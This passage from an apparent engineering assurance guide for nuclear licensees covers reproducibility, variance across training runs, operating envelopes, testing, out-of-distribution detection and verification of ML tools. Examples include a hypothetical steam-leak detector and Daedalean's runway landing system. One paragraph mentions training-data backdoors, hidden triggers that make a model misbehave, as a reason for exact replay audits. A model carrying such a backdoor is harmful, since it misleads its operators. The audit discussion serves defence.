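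Simpler models can avoid the problem. Training a linear model means searching for a single best solution, and Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by the smallest possible amount hardly altered the path training took towards it. This gives a licensee one more reason to consider the simplest technology that meets the need.

### Training the same model twice

Developers can now remove all of this variation with enough work. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports medical models whose weights were identical in separate runs on the same hardware, as shown by matching hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. Rewriting one troublesome operation slowed training by about 1%, while the general setting for repeatable runs in PyTorch, a widely used software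 library, slows it by 20–30%.

Getting identical weights on different hardware takes more effort. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. They fixed the order of every addition and used a single rounding rule for a × b + c. They calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and they made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. They also published the training data and a copy of the weights from every 100th step. An ordinary computer would take too long to replay the whole run, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical training on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

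Donaghy and colleagues wanted exact agreement for security reasons. A few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and an approximate check of the training could miss them. This is a good argument for exact repetition when a licensee has reason to doubt a supplier's account of the training. For a model as small as the leak detector, one auditor could probably replay the whole run.

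Inspectors should check what a supplier means by "reproducible". Donaghy and colleagues call a computation "deterministic" if it gives the same result every time on one machine, and "reproducible" only if it also gives the same result on different hardware. Many suppliers who advertise reproducible training may have shown only that it is deterministic.

### When the same input gives the same output

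Adelard lists consistency among the benefits of automation. It reasons that an AI component, like any other software, always responds to identical inputs with identical outputs. It suggests that a tool could therefore run alongside an operator and flag disagreements, which would help most with monotonous tasks.

The statement is true of the leak detector if the weights stay fixed, no step uses random numbers, and the tool processes one recording at a time on the same computer with the same software. If the licensee replaces the GPU, the last digits of the model's score may change, but this will alter the output only when the score is very close to the alarm threshold.

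Adelard's statement is often untrue of language-model services. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users can often set the "temperature" to zero so that the service always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

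In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

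The same prompt can produce different answers because of other traffic on the server. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, which grows when the server is busy. The GPU routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. The server is still deterministic in the strict sense that an identical batch would give identical results, but users can't control what else is in the batch.

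Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. To measure the slowdown, the company timed a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, generating 1,000 short texts. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first version of the fix took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. Another team later reduced the extra time to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

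More recent methods are designed to avoid slowing down every request. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, keeps the batch size fixed and protects only the requests that need repeatable output. It also notes that, in practice, current serving systems do not provide reproducibility. A licensee that runs an open model on its own computers can install one of these fixes, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the supplier to do so.

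Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the first difference between the outputs was harmless. A difference would matter more if a model left a crack out of its summary of an inspection report. An investigator who sent the same prompt a week later might get a summary that mentioned the crack and never discover how the error arose. The licensee should therefore keep the text that staff used, because it may be impossible to generate again.

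### Equal scores, different decisions

If retraining gives a different model, a licensee will want to know how much it differs. The overall score usually changes little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

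Most of that small spread came from which images were in the test set. Jordan divided the test images into two halves and selected the quarter of models that scored best on one half. On the other half, those models beat the average by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of the models' scores would have been about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. A developer who trains 50 versions and submits the one with the best test score is therefore reporting a higher score for a model that is barely better than the rest, so the inspector should ask how many versions the developer trained.

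Jordan found exceptions, including the language model BERT-Large. Across 1,000 runs adapting it to a new task, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences in quality. For such a model, choosing the best of several runs makes sense, as long as the developer tests the chosen version on fresh data.

Individual decisions vary much more than overall scores. Two versions of the leak detector could each miss 50 of the 1,000 leak recordings in the test and have the same score, but miss different recordings. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of each medical image classifier they studied, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 versions did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell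 classifier to 50% for one breast ultrasound classifier.

Nearly all of the versions were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but this isn't strong evidence that they were equally good. For one ultrasound model, the versions' accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points. A test that doesn't detect a difference that large is probably too small to prove much about any of the versions.

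Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several versions together and referring a case to an expert when the versions disagree. This would suit a tool whose output a person already checks. It can't catch errors that all the versions share, though, and the study found some images that every version got wrong.

Many tools also report a probability, which can vary a good deal between training runs. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of a neural network's estimates typically spanned 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was about as accurate overall and gave the same estimate every time when trained without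 random steps.

In Miller and Blume's results for 500 patients, drawing new training sets had a larger effect than changing the seed, widening the range to between 39 and 49 points. They nevertheless describe the two effects as comparable. A project with little data would probably gain more stability by collecting more than by controlling the seed.

A wide range of estimates across versions does not always change a decision. Miller and Blume also used records of heart-attack patients, with a treatment threshold at a 7% risk of death. The estimates varied most for patients far above the threshold, whom nearly every version classed as high-risk. The developer of the leak detector should therefore count the alarms that appear or disappear between versions, as well as measure how much the scores move.

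### Underspecification

Versions with equal test scores can differ even more when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed, rather than the data, determines which of these models the developer gets.

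Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones. The pixelated images are an extreme case, since no licensee would knowingly use a classifier that is wrong four times in five.

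A medical example in the same study is closer to normal use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. The probabilities from two of the models were equally reliable for the four familiar cameras, but not for the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the increase in variation.

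Underspecification differs from shortcuts such as the hospital name in the X-rays. Most retrained models would probably learn that shortcut until someone corrected the data. An underspecified training process may produce one model that copes with a new microphone and another that doesn't, even when the data has no such fault.

The leak detector's training data cover only full power. Two versions could both find 950 of the 1,000 leak recordings, yet one could raise constant alarms during start-up while the other raises none, and the test score would not show the difference. If the licensee wants to use the tool during start-up, the developer must run start-up tests on the exact version that will go into the plant. Good results from an earlier version don't show that a retrained one will behave the same way, even if the data, code and overall score are the same.

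### What to freeze and archive

The evidence applies to one particular model, so the licensee must be able to show that this model is the one in use. Adelard recommends placing everything that may affect the model's behaviour under configuration control, which means recording it and restricting changes to it. It singles out the order of the training data, which it says can significantly affect the result. Adelard also warns that AI development is often experimental, so a developer can easily lose track of which combination of data and settings produced the final model.

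For the leak detector, the archive might contain the following:

| Item | What it helps to repeat |
|---|---|
| Final weights and their hash, alarm threshold, code that prepares each recording | Outputs and test results |
| Type and number of GPUs, versions of drivers and libraries, batch size | Outputs and training |
| Training and validation data, labels, order of the examples | Training |
| Training code and settings, seeds, starting weights | Training |
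| Copies of the weights from intermediate steps | Training, one part at a time |
| Test data, scoring code, the model's output for every test recording | Test results |
| Scores of all the versions trained, including rejected ones | Test results, by showing whether the developer picked a lucky run |

The archive should also include the libraries' own settings for repeatable runs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) lists several, but cautions that they are not enough for a "regulatory-grade audit" because differences between library versions can still change the last few decimal places of the results.

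Hardware is the hardest item to preserve. A nuclear plant may run for 60 years, and nobody will be selling the same GPU by then. The licensee can keep a spare machine for a while. It can also store a few thousand inputs with the approved model's outputs, then rerun the inputs on any replacement hardware. If every alarm decision matches and the scores agree to, say, five decimal places, the licensee has good evidence that the model works the same on the new machine. The stored inputs should include some with scores close to the alarm threshold, where a rounding difference could change the decision.

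When a supplier hosts the model, the licensee can't control most of the items in the table. It can't archive the weights, fix the library versions or control the batch, and it may not learn when any of these change. It can keep the prompts, settings, dates, complete outputs and whatever version name the service reports. These records show what the service produced on a given day, but they can't be used to rerun the model once the supplier has withdrawn it. A contract could require the supplier to keep a fixed version available for a stated period, although commercial secrecy may limit how much of this the licensee can check. If a decision depends on repeatable output, it is safer to use a model that the licensee can store and run itself.

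### Exact repetition or an agreed tolerance

Exact repetition is easy to judge by checking whether two files match. It is the right test for confirming that the installed weights are the approved ones and for auditing where they came from. It is a poor test of whether a retrained model is good enough, because a harmless rounding difference would cause a failure and a useless model would pass if it were retrained with a fixed seed.

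For retrained models, the developer and the licensee can instead agree how much the results may vary. For example, *Nanopath* (2026), a project on models for analysing tissue images, trained two versions of its method three times each. On a score with a maximum of one, the standard deviations were 0.0023 and 0.0004, or 0.0017 when combined. Partly because of this variation, the project counts a change to the method as a reliable improvement only if it raises the score by at least 0.004.

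A threshold based on six runs is better than none, but six runs are not many. If the combined standard deviation is right and the scores follow a normal distribution, repeating a run would produce an "improvement" of that size about once in 20 attempts. With the larger of the two standard deviations, it would happen about once in nine.

A developer of a safety tool could set the tolerance more carefully. Suppose the developer trains the leak detector ten times with different seeds and tests every version on the same 1,000 leak recordings. The versions find 950, 944, 953, 947, 956, 949, 941, 952, 948 and 950 of them. The average is 949 and the standard deviation is 4.3. For a single new run, the usual 95% range is

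949 ± 2.26 × 4.3 × √(1 + 1/10), or roughly 939 to 959.

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only ten runs. The square root accounts for the uncertainty in the average. If a retrained version finds 930 recordings, something other than the seed has probably changed, and the developer should look for it before going further. With only three runs and the same standard deviation, the range would be more than twice as wide, about 927 to 971, and 930 would pass. The licensee should ask how many runs a tolerance is based on, because fewer runs usually make it more lenient.

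Some models are too expensive to train ten times. For tools with two possible outputs, Jordan derived a rough formula for how much the error rate varies between training runs. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. The leak detector made 130 errors on 5,000 test recordings, an error rate of 2.6%, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, or about eight recordings. The formula assumes that the test recordings are independent and resemble the training data. Many of the recordings come from the same leak, so the true spread could be larger.

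The tolerance must not replace the performance requirement. If the detector must find 95% of the leak recordings, five of the ten versions fail, although they are probably no worse than the five that pass. The developer should improve the method until its average is comfortably above 95%, instead of submitting a version that happened to pass.

A limit on the total also does not restrict which leaks the model finds. The developer can compare the ten runs in pairs, 45 in all, and count the recordings on which each pair's outputs differ. If no pair differs on more than 160 of the 5,000 test recordings, a new version that differs from the approved one on 220 needs an explanation, even if it finds 949 leaks. The licensee could also refuse any version that misses a real leak the approved version found.

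An independent team that gathers its own test data needs a wider tolerance, because a new sample adds random variation. If each test set had 1,000 independent leaks and the true detection rate were 95%, the two results would differ by up to 1.9 percentage points in 95% of cases, even with the same model. A result of 93.5% would be compatible with the developer's 95%. But the developer's test set contains only six real leaks, so its figure is much less certain than this calculation assumes.

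## Defining the operating envelope and testing across it

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. The licensee therefore has to write down the conditions and inputs for which it intends to use the tool, and the developer has to show that the tests cover them. Engineers call this full range the operating envelope or, in aviation and road transport, the operational design domain.

### Writing an envelope

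For the invented leak detector, an envelope might begin like this:

| Condition | Range | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 95–100%, steady for an hour | The tool displays "not monitoring" and staff walk round the hall every four hours. |
| Background noise | 70–95 decibels | The tool marks the microphone as unavailable. |
| Microphones | At least 11 of 12 working | Same as for reactor power. |
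| Steam flow from the leak | At least 5 kilograms an hour | None possible. A yearly inspection covers smaller leaks. |
| Distance from leak to microphone | Up to 15 metres | None possible. The licensee places microphones within range of every valve and flange. |

Plant instruments can measure the first three conditions, so the tool can stop when one of them goes out of range. Nobody can measure the size or position of an undetected leak, so those two conditions limit what the licensee may claim but can't trigger any action while the tool is running.

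The operating envelope should list the likely sensor faults, rather than only requiring that sensors be "working", and state whether the tool must cope with or detect each one. Adelard expects surprising behaviour to be more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, and gives failures of connected components as an example. A microphone that slowly loses high frequencies as dust collects is harder to notice than a dead one, because it still delivers plausible sound and the model may go on reporting "no leak". Playing a test tone through a loudspeaker every morning would reveal this fault.

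Stating each range separately also hides difficult combinations. A leak of 5 kilograms an hour, 15 metres from the microphone, in 95 decibels of noise, is within every range in the table but probably inaudible. The licensee could allow for this by making a narrower claim for noisy conditions, for example that the tool detects only leaks above 10 kilograms an hour within 8 metres.

The developer can't describe the operating conditions alone. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. They want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators to agree on the operating conditions at different levels of detail, because each group uses the description differently.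 For instance, an AI engineer needs it to choose training data, while a safety engineer needs it to set error tolerances.

### Requirements that someone can check

An operating envelope defines the conditions in which the tool must work, but not how well it must work. One sample requirement in the runway study is that the network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing. This sets no limit on error, so a network that is wrong by 40 degrees would still meet it. Another sample requirement calls for training data with all known variations that can affect the output, which no tester could fully verify. Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as illustrations and do not address their quality, but a licensee would have to.

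For the leak detector, the licensee could set a level for each condition:

| Condition | Leaks that must raise an alarm within ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Over 20 kilograms an hour, all microphones working | 99% |
| 5–20 kilograms an hour, all microphones working | 95% |
| 5–20 kilograms an hour, nearest microphone out of service | 85% |

These levels are per leak, not per recording. A good score per recording doesn't guarantee a good score per leak, because misses are rarely random. A microphone makes ten recordings in ten minutes. If the model missed half of them at random, it would still catch 99.9% of leaks at least once. But if a pump masks the sound of one particular leak, the model will probably miss it in all ten recordings.

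The limit on false alarms depends on how many the staff can check. Suppose operators can check three a day. Twelve microphones make 17,280 recordings a day, so the model can raise a false alarm on at most one recording in 5,760. The 2% rate in the developer's test is about 115 times that limit.

The developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the alarm threshold. In Adelard's example, a designer can bias face recognition at a secure door towards refusing entry because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong admission. The licensee should require the developer to meet both levels at the same threshold, since the developer could otherwise meet each one with a different setting.

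### Why tests at the edges are not enough

Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundaries, such as the pressure at which a program shuts down the reactor. The likely mistakes are a wrong number or a "greater than or equal to" where the programmer meant "greater than". Tests just below, at and just above the limit would reveal either mistake. A few tests are enough away from the limit, because the tester can read the code to confirm that the program does not treat any of those values differently.

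A neural network also has boundaries at which its output changes, but nobody chose them. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an example from the Swiss company Daedalean's work with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in which a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor stands on a roughly cone-shaped pylon.

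A traffic cone on a clear day is far from the limit of any condition that an engineer would write into an operating envelope. A tester could run thousands of tests that vary distance, visibility and the angle of the sun without ever including a cone. Tests at the edges of the envelope are still worth running because models often do badly there, but they provide little evidence about performance in the middle.

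### Counting combinations

Testing every combination of operating conditions can be impractical. If ten conditions affect the sound of a leak and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. Recording one minute of each would take about 19,000 years.

Pairwise testing is a common compromise in which the developer covers every combination of ranges for any two conditions, rather than for all ten. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions from ten, and each choice has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of ranges, which makes 4,500 pairs. A single test sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 pairs. The developer therefore needs at least 100 tests, and a known mathematical arrangement covers all 4,500 pairs with 121.

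If some pair of ranges always causes a failure, whatever the other eight conditions are, at least one of the 121 tests will fail. This suits conventional software, in which a fault often depends on one or two settings. It is much weaker evidence for a learned model:

- Three conditions may cause a failure only in combination. There are 120,000 such triples, and 121 tests can cover at most 14,520 of them, or 12%.
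- A model may fail only some of the time. If it misses 20% of leaks under some pair of conditions, it will pass a single test of that pair four times out of five.
- The cause may not be on the list. No arrangement of distance, noise and reactor power includes a traffic cone.

A coverage figure is useful mainly for finding gaps. It shows an inspector which parts of the operating envelope the developer has tested, but not how well the tool performs there.

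### A runway-landing system

Daedalean's camera-based landing system is one of the few cases in which a developer has published an operating envelope, coverage figures and flight tests together. EASA and Daedalean first studied the use of neural networks in aviation in a joint project, and continued that work in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2021, updated 2024). Daedalean then spent a year applying the resulting development process with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the outcome.

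The system guides small aircraft towards a runway using a single camera. One neural network finds the runway in the picture. Another takes a small crop around it and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its sides. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position, then smooths the result over time. This division makes the learned part easier to check, because if the outline drawn over the picture matches the runway and the database is correct, the calculated position must be right.

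The developers based the envelope on how pilots normally land small private aircraft in daylight:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3–2 nautical miles |
| Angle of descent | 2.5–8° |
| Sideways deviation from the centreline | Under 5° |
| Camera direction | Under 30° to the side, 20° of pitch and 30° of roll |
| Visibility | Over 4 kilometres |
| Sun | Over 5° above the horizon |
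| Runway | Hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

They also listed what the system would not do, including touchdown, landing without engine power and choosing between parallel runways. They then turned the conditions into requirements that software can check on each image, such as brightness between 30 and 140 and contrast between 25 and 95.

For training and validation, Daedalean labelled more than 200,000 photographs from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. To measure coverage, the developers divided each of three position parameters into ten ranges, which gave 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one image. The empty ones were mostly situations too dangerous to fly on purpose, such as a steep approach from far to one side. Dividing all six parameters that describe the aircraft's position and direction would have given a million boxes, and 200,000 images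 could have filled at most a fifth of them. The data also had too little bad weather, no desert landscapes and no runways wider than 50 metres.

Balduzzi and colleagues add that, besides filling the boxes, the images should occur in about the same proportions as in real use. The project did not fully check this.

Partway through training, the developers measured errors separately for several groups of images held out of training. One of the six outputs fixes where the near end of the runway lies in the picture. Its errors, in pixels, were as follows:

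| Images | Median error | 95% of errors were below |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Known runway, new approach: Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Known runway, new approach: Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Known runway, new approach: Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 |

The developers concluded that the network had memorised some features of the runways in its training data.

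Flight tests of a vision-based landing system in Florida in March 2021 covered 18 approaches, with FAA staff on board. On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3° of the satellite-navigation track most of the way. Results on unfamiliar runways were mixed. At Vero Beach, the system worked on every approach to one runway, despite severe glare. On two of the four approaches to the parallel runway, the other runway came into view first, and the system correctly gave no guidance because its estimate of its own uncertainty was very high. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

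The participants disagreed about how well the system worked in low light. The developers describe the guidance as still useful when the runway was barely visible, but the FAA's pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect runways they could see.

One error originated outside the networks, in a database that had a slightly wrong width for one runway. This made the system underestimate the aircraft's distance and height. An operating envelope defined only for the camera would not have covered this error.

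The largest gap in the evidence is that the project had no independent test set. The developers tested on validation images that they had already used to guide training. To illustrate how a performance guarantee would work, they assumed a million test images with the same errors. They estimated that a real set of that size would need 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, followed by about six weeks of labelling by 20 people. Because an approach lasts about 90 seconds, even a million images would come from only about 1,850 approaches, and images from the same approach are far from independent.

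They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased and would have distorted the later analysis. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but an inspector reviewing a safety case would want to know more about that runway than any other.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and describe the work as a research exercise on a system still in design. Failures would be more serious with greater autonomy. They classify undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic on an aircraft without a pilot, and say that such an aircraft would need an independent system to cross-check the guidance. EASA has since used the landing system as one of the worked examples in its guidance.

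### Testing each condition separately

Some of these gaps are cheaper to close than others. The simplest step is stratified testing, in which the developer divides the envelope into groups and reports a score for each. The runway-alignment study shows why one overall score is not enough. Its network had training images from morning, afternoon, overcast weather and night. Paul and colleagues give its mean squared error, for which lower is better, on each group of test images:

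| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The average error is 6.4, which doesn't describe any of the four conditions. A licensee that saw only the average would underestimate the system by day and greatly overestimate it at night. More night images alone would not solve the problem, because a network trained only on night images had an error of 21.6 at night, worse than the network trained on all the images.

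Stratified testing works only for groups that someone thought to define, and small groups give uncertain results. If the model finds 18 of 20 leaks near one type of valve, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate there runs from about 68% to 99%. A developer who divides 1,000 leak recordings into 50 groups will have an average of only 20 per group, and many of the results will be about this uncertain.

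### Filling gaps with simulation

Simulation can supply examples of rare or dangerous conditions. Daedalean made 30,000 simulated runway images, and the software that generated them also supplied exact labels. A developer could use such images to cover parts of the operating envelope that are too dangerous to fly in.

Good results in simulation may not carry over to the real world. In Daedalean's table, the network did better on simulated images than on any of the real ones, and its median error on unfamiliar real runways was more than 20 times its median error on simulated images. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulated test images were a random sample from the same collection as the simulated training images. But Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the simulated score does not indicate real-world performance.

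The developer can measure part of the difference between simulated and real results by recreating real tests in simulation. For the leak detector, engineers could take 200 real recordings, simulate the same leaks in the same conditions, and check whether the model misses the same ones in both. If it does, simulated results for similar conditions become more credible. The developer cannot run this check for conditions that have no real recordings, which are the conditions where it most needs the simulation.

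The runway-alignment study relies entirely on a flight simulator. All 26,396 test images show one runway from a camera on one type of aircraft. That many images give a quite precise estimate of the error on the simulated runway, but no evidence about the error on another runway or with a real camera.

### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary conditions, where the model usually does well. A search program instead looks for conditions that make the model fail. It might start with a recording of a leak that the model detects, add a little crane noise, and check whether the model's score falls. If the score falls, the program keeps the change and tries another. After a few thousand steps, it may find that the model misses leaks whenever a compressor starts up at the same moment.

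An example like this proves that the failure exists, and the developer can then limit the envelope or collect more data. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it may have covered the wrong cases or stopped too early. The results also can't give a failure rate, since the program was built to pick bad cases. If the search alters recordings too much, it may find failures that could never happen in the plant.

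Developers can also look through data they already have. Daedalean examined the images with the largest errors and found three main kinds: those showing very distant runways, those showing very close runways, and those that people had labelled wrongly but the network had got right.

To learn which parts of an image the network relied on, the developers blurred one small square at a time and measured how much the estimated position changed. Blurring the runway's corners and edges or the horizon changed the estimate most, as an engineer would hope. A strong effect from blurring a nearby building would have suggested that the network had learned a shortcut. Balduzzi and colleagues note that such methods can provide evidence that the network uses the right features but cannot guarantee that it will work on new images.

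### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No test programme will include everything that happens in service, so many designs add a detector that rejects inputs unlike the training data. Daedalean's design had two kinds. One was ordinary software that checked whether the aircraft was within the envelope and whether the image had acceptable brightness and contrast. The other used four copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights. Each copy estimated the runway's outline and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system rejected the image if the estimates differed widely or were highly uncertain.

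The developers tested this second detector on images in which the first network had wrongly found a runway. At the threshold they chose, they report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. They define both terms by the images the detector rejects, but the way the two figures change with the threshold makes sense only if they describe the images it accepts. On that reading, the detector accepted 96.4% of the images with a runway, and 98.6% of the images it accepted had one.

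Neither figure is the miss rate, which is the share of bad images that the detector accepted. If the test had 1,000 images with runways, the detector accepted 964 of them and about 14 bad ones. Those 14 would be a miss rate of 1.4% if the test had 1,000 bad images, but 14% if it had only 100. An inspector should therefore ask for the miss rate.

The test also covered only one kind of unfamiliar image, a crop without a runway. The developers list others, such as camera faults and landscapes outside the envelope, but give no results for them. They had not finished the detector in time for the Florida flights, so it was switched off and those flights provide no evidence about it.

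The detector also rejected some valid images, in which the runway was very far away, very close or hard to see. This in effect made the operating envelope smaller than the one the developers had written. The position check may create another problem because it needs a rough position from another system, for which Balduzzi and colleagues suggest satellite navigation and motion sensors. Yet one purpose of the landing system is to help when satellite navigation fails. Unless the aircraft has another source for that position, it would then lose part of the protection.

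Paul and colleagues point out that an image can look entirely normal and still produce a wrong output, which a filter on the inputs won't catch. Their design therefore has three cameras, each with its own network. If all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight computer must announce a failure. Like any comparison between models, this can't catch a mistake that all three networks share. One question they leave open is how to define an "off-nominal" image precisely enough to build a good filter.

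### Formal verification

All the methods so far test individual inputs. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, such as "if no pixel changes by more than 2%, the estimated heading changes by less than 1°". The verifier represents the network as a set of equations. In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

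Suppose a toy network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One unit outputs the larger of 2x − 1 and zero, and another outputs the larger of 1 − 2x and zero. The network adds the two. Is the sum always below 1.5?

- Each unit outputs at most 1, so a quick estimate puts the maximum at 2. This proves nothing.
- The verifier then splits the range at x = 0.5. Below that point the first unit always outputs zero, and above it the second one does. In both halves the total is at most 1, so the statement is true.

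Each unit may need a split like this, and every split can double the number of cases, so 32 units can produce up to 2³² cases, or about 4.3 billion. Verifiers can rule out many cases without examining them one by one, but large networks remain much harder to verify than small ones.

The runway-alignment network shows what a developer may give up to make a proof possible. Its creators cropped each camera image, removed the colour and shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels so that they could analyse the network with a verifier called Marabou. The network therefore receives only 128 greyscale values, and its four layers have 128, 16, 8 and 8 units. Daedalean's outline network takes 128 × 128 pixels in colour, or 49,152 numbers, and each of its four copies has more than two million weights. One team chose the smaller design for one tool, so its size isn't the upper limit for verification. Still, Paul and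 colleagues used the small network in 2026 to study assurance for the most critical class of aviation software, and their safety argument doesn't require a formal proof.

Besides the limit on size, the statement to be proved must be written as mathematics. A small change in every pixel is easy to express this way, but "any picture of a runway in light snow" is not. In practice, the developer may prove that the output is stable around each of 10,000 test images but prove nothing about the images in between. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that always reports a heading of zero is perfectly stable but usually wrong.

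The proof also covers only what happens after the image has been shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. A fault in the shrinking step could invalidate the result, so Paul and colleagues want engineers to verify that step separately and to use exactly the same processing in development, testing and service. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect that techniques for verifying AI in high-consequence uses may eventually be developed, but would want to see them clearly demonstrated first. For now, a proof can support a narrow claim about a small network, such as one that takes a few sensor readings.

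### Moving a tool to another plant or room

Suppose the leak detector performs well for two years and the licensee wants to install it in a pump room at another plant. The valves are similar and the steam is the same, but the room is smaller, its bare concrete walls echo, and one of the pumps hisses. The model's weights mix general features of steam leaks with features of the original turbine hall, and nobody can separate the two by inspecting the weights.

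Daedalean's results on unfamiliar runways are a warning for nuclear plants, because runways follow international standards and look far more alike than rooms in nuclear plants do. The licensee also cannot rely on the tool to flag when its output is unreliable. If the landing network had estimated its uncertainty correctly, about 68% of its errors would have been within one standard deviation of zero. For the near end of unfamiliar runways, the figure was 27%. It was 28% at Brno, where the network had trained on the runway, so poor estimates of uncertainty are not confined to new sites.

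The licensee can reuse some of the original evidence, namely the software tests, the method for labelling recordings and most of the written envelope. It should compare the envelope with the new room line by line, including details that seem minor, such as the microphone's make and mounting height. The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the thresholds for alarms and unfamiliar inputs all need new evidence.

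The false alarm rate is the easy part to test. Four weeks of silent running, during which the tool records its alarms but nobody acts on them, would produce 483,840 recordings from 12 microphones. A limit of three false alarms a day would allow at most 84 in that time. Staff would have to check each alarm against the plant, in case it was a real leak.

Evidence about detection takes longer to collect, because the new room may not have a leak for years. Engineers can play recorded leaks through loudspeakers at each valve, which tests the echoes and the microphones, although a loudspeaker doesn't reproduce every feature of escaping steam. Until real leaks occur, the licensee could use the tool in addition to its existing inspections.

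The developer could also retrain the model with recordings from the new room. This would probably improve its performance there, but the two years of good service are evidence about the old model. Keeping one model for every site avoids this problem and lets the plants pool their experience, although they then all share the model's weaknesses.

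## How reliable the model can be shown to be, and what safeguards must carry

Tests across the operating envelope show where a tool works. A nuclear safety analysis must also estimate how often the tool will fail. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, engineers state this as a failure probability per demand, which is the chance that the equipment fails each time it is needed. For the leak detector, each leak is a demand, and the detector fails if it raises no alarm.

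### The number of tests

Suppose that a tool fails on a proportion p of demands. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the tool is any better. The tester therefore chooses a small probability, a, of passing a tool that bad, and sets n so that (1 − p)ⁿ = a. Taking logarithms gives

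n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence, a is 0.01. To rule out one failure in 1,000, n = −4.605 / −0.0010005, or about 4,600 tests.

If the tester accepts one failure, n has to be larger, because a bad tool can now pass by failing either none of the n tests or exactly one. The condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = a.

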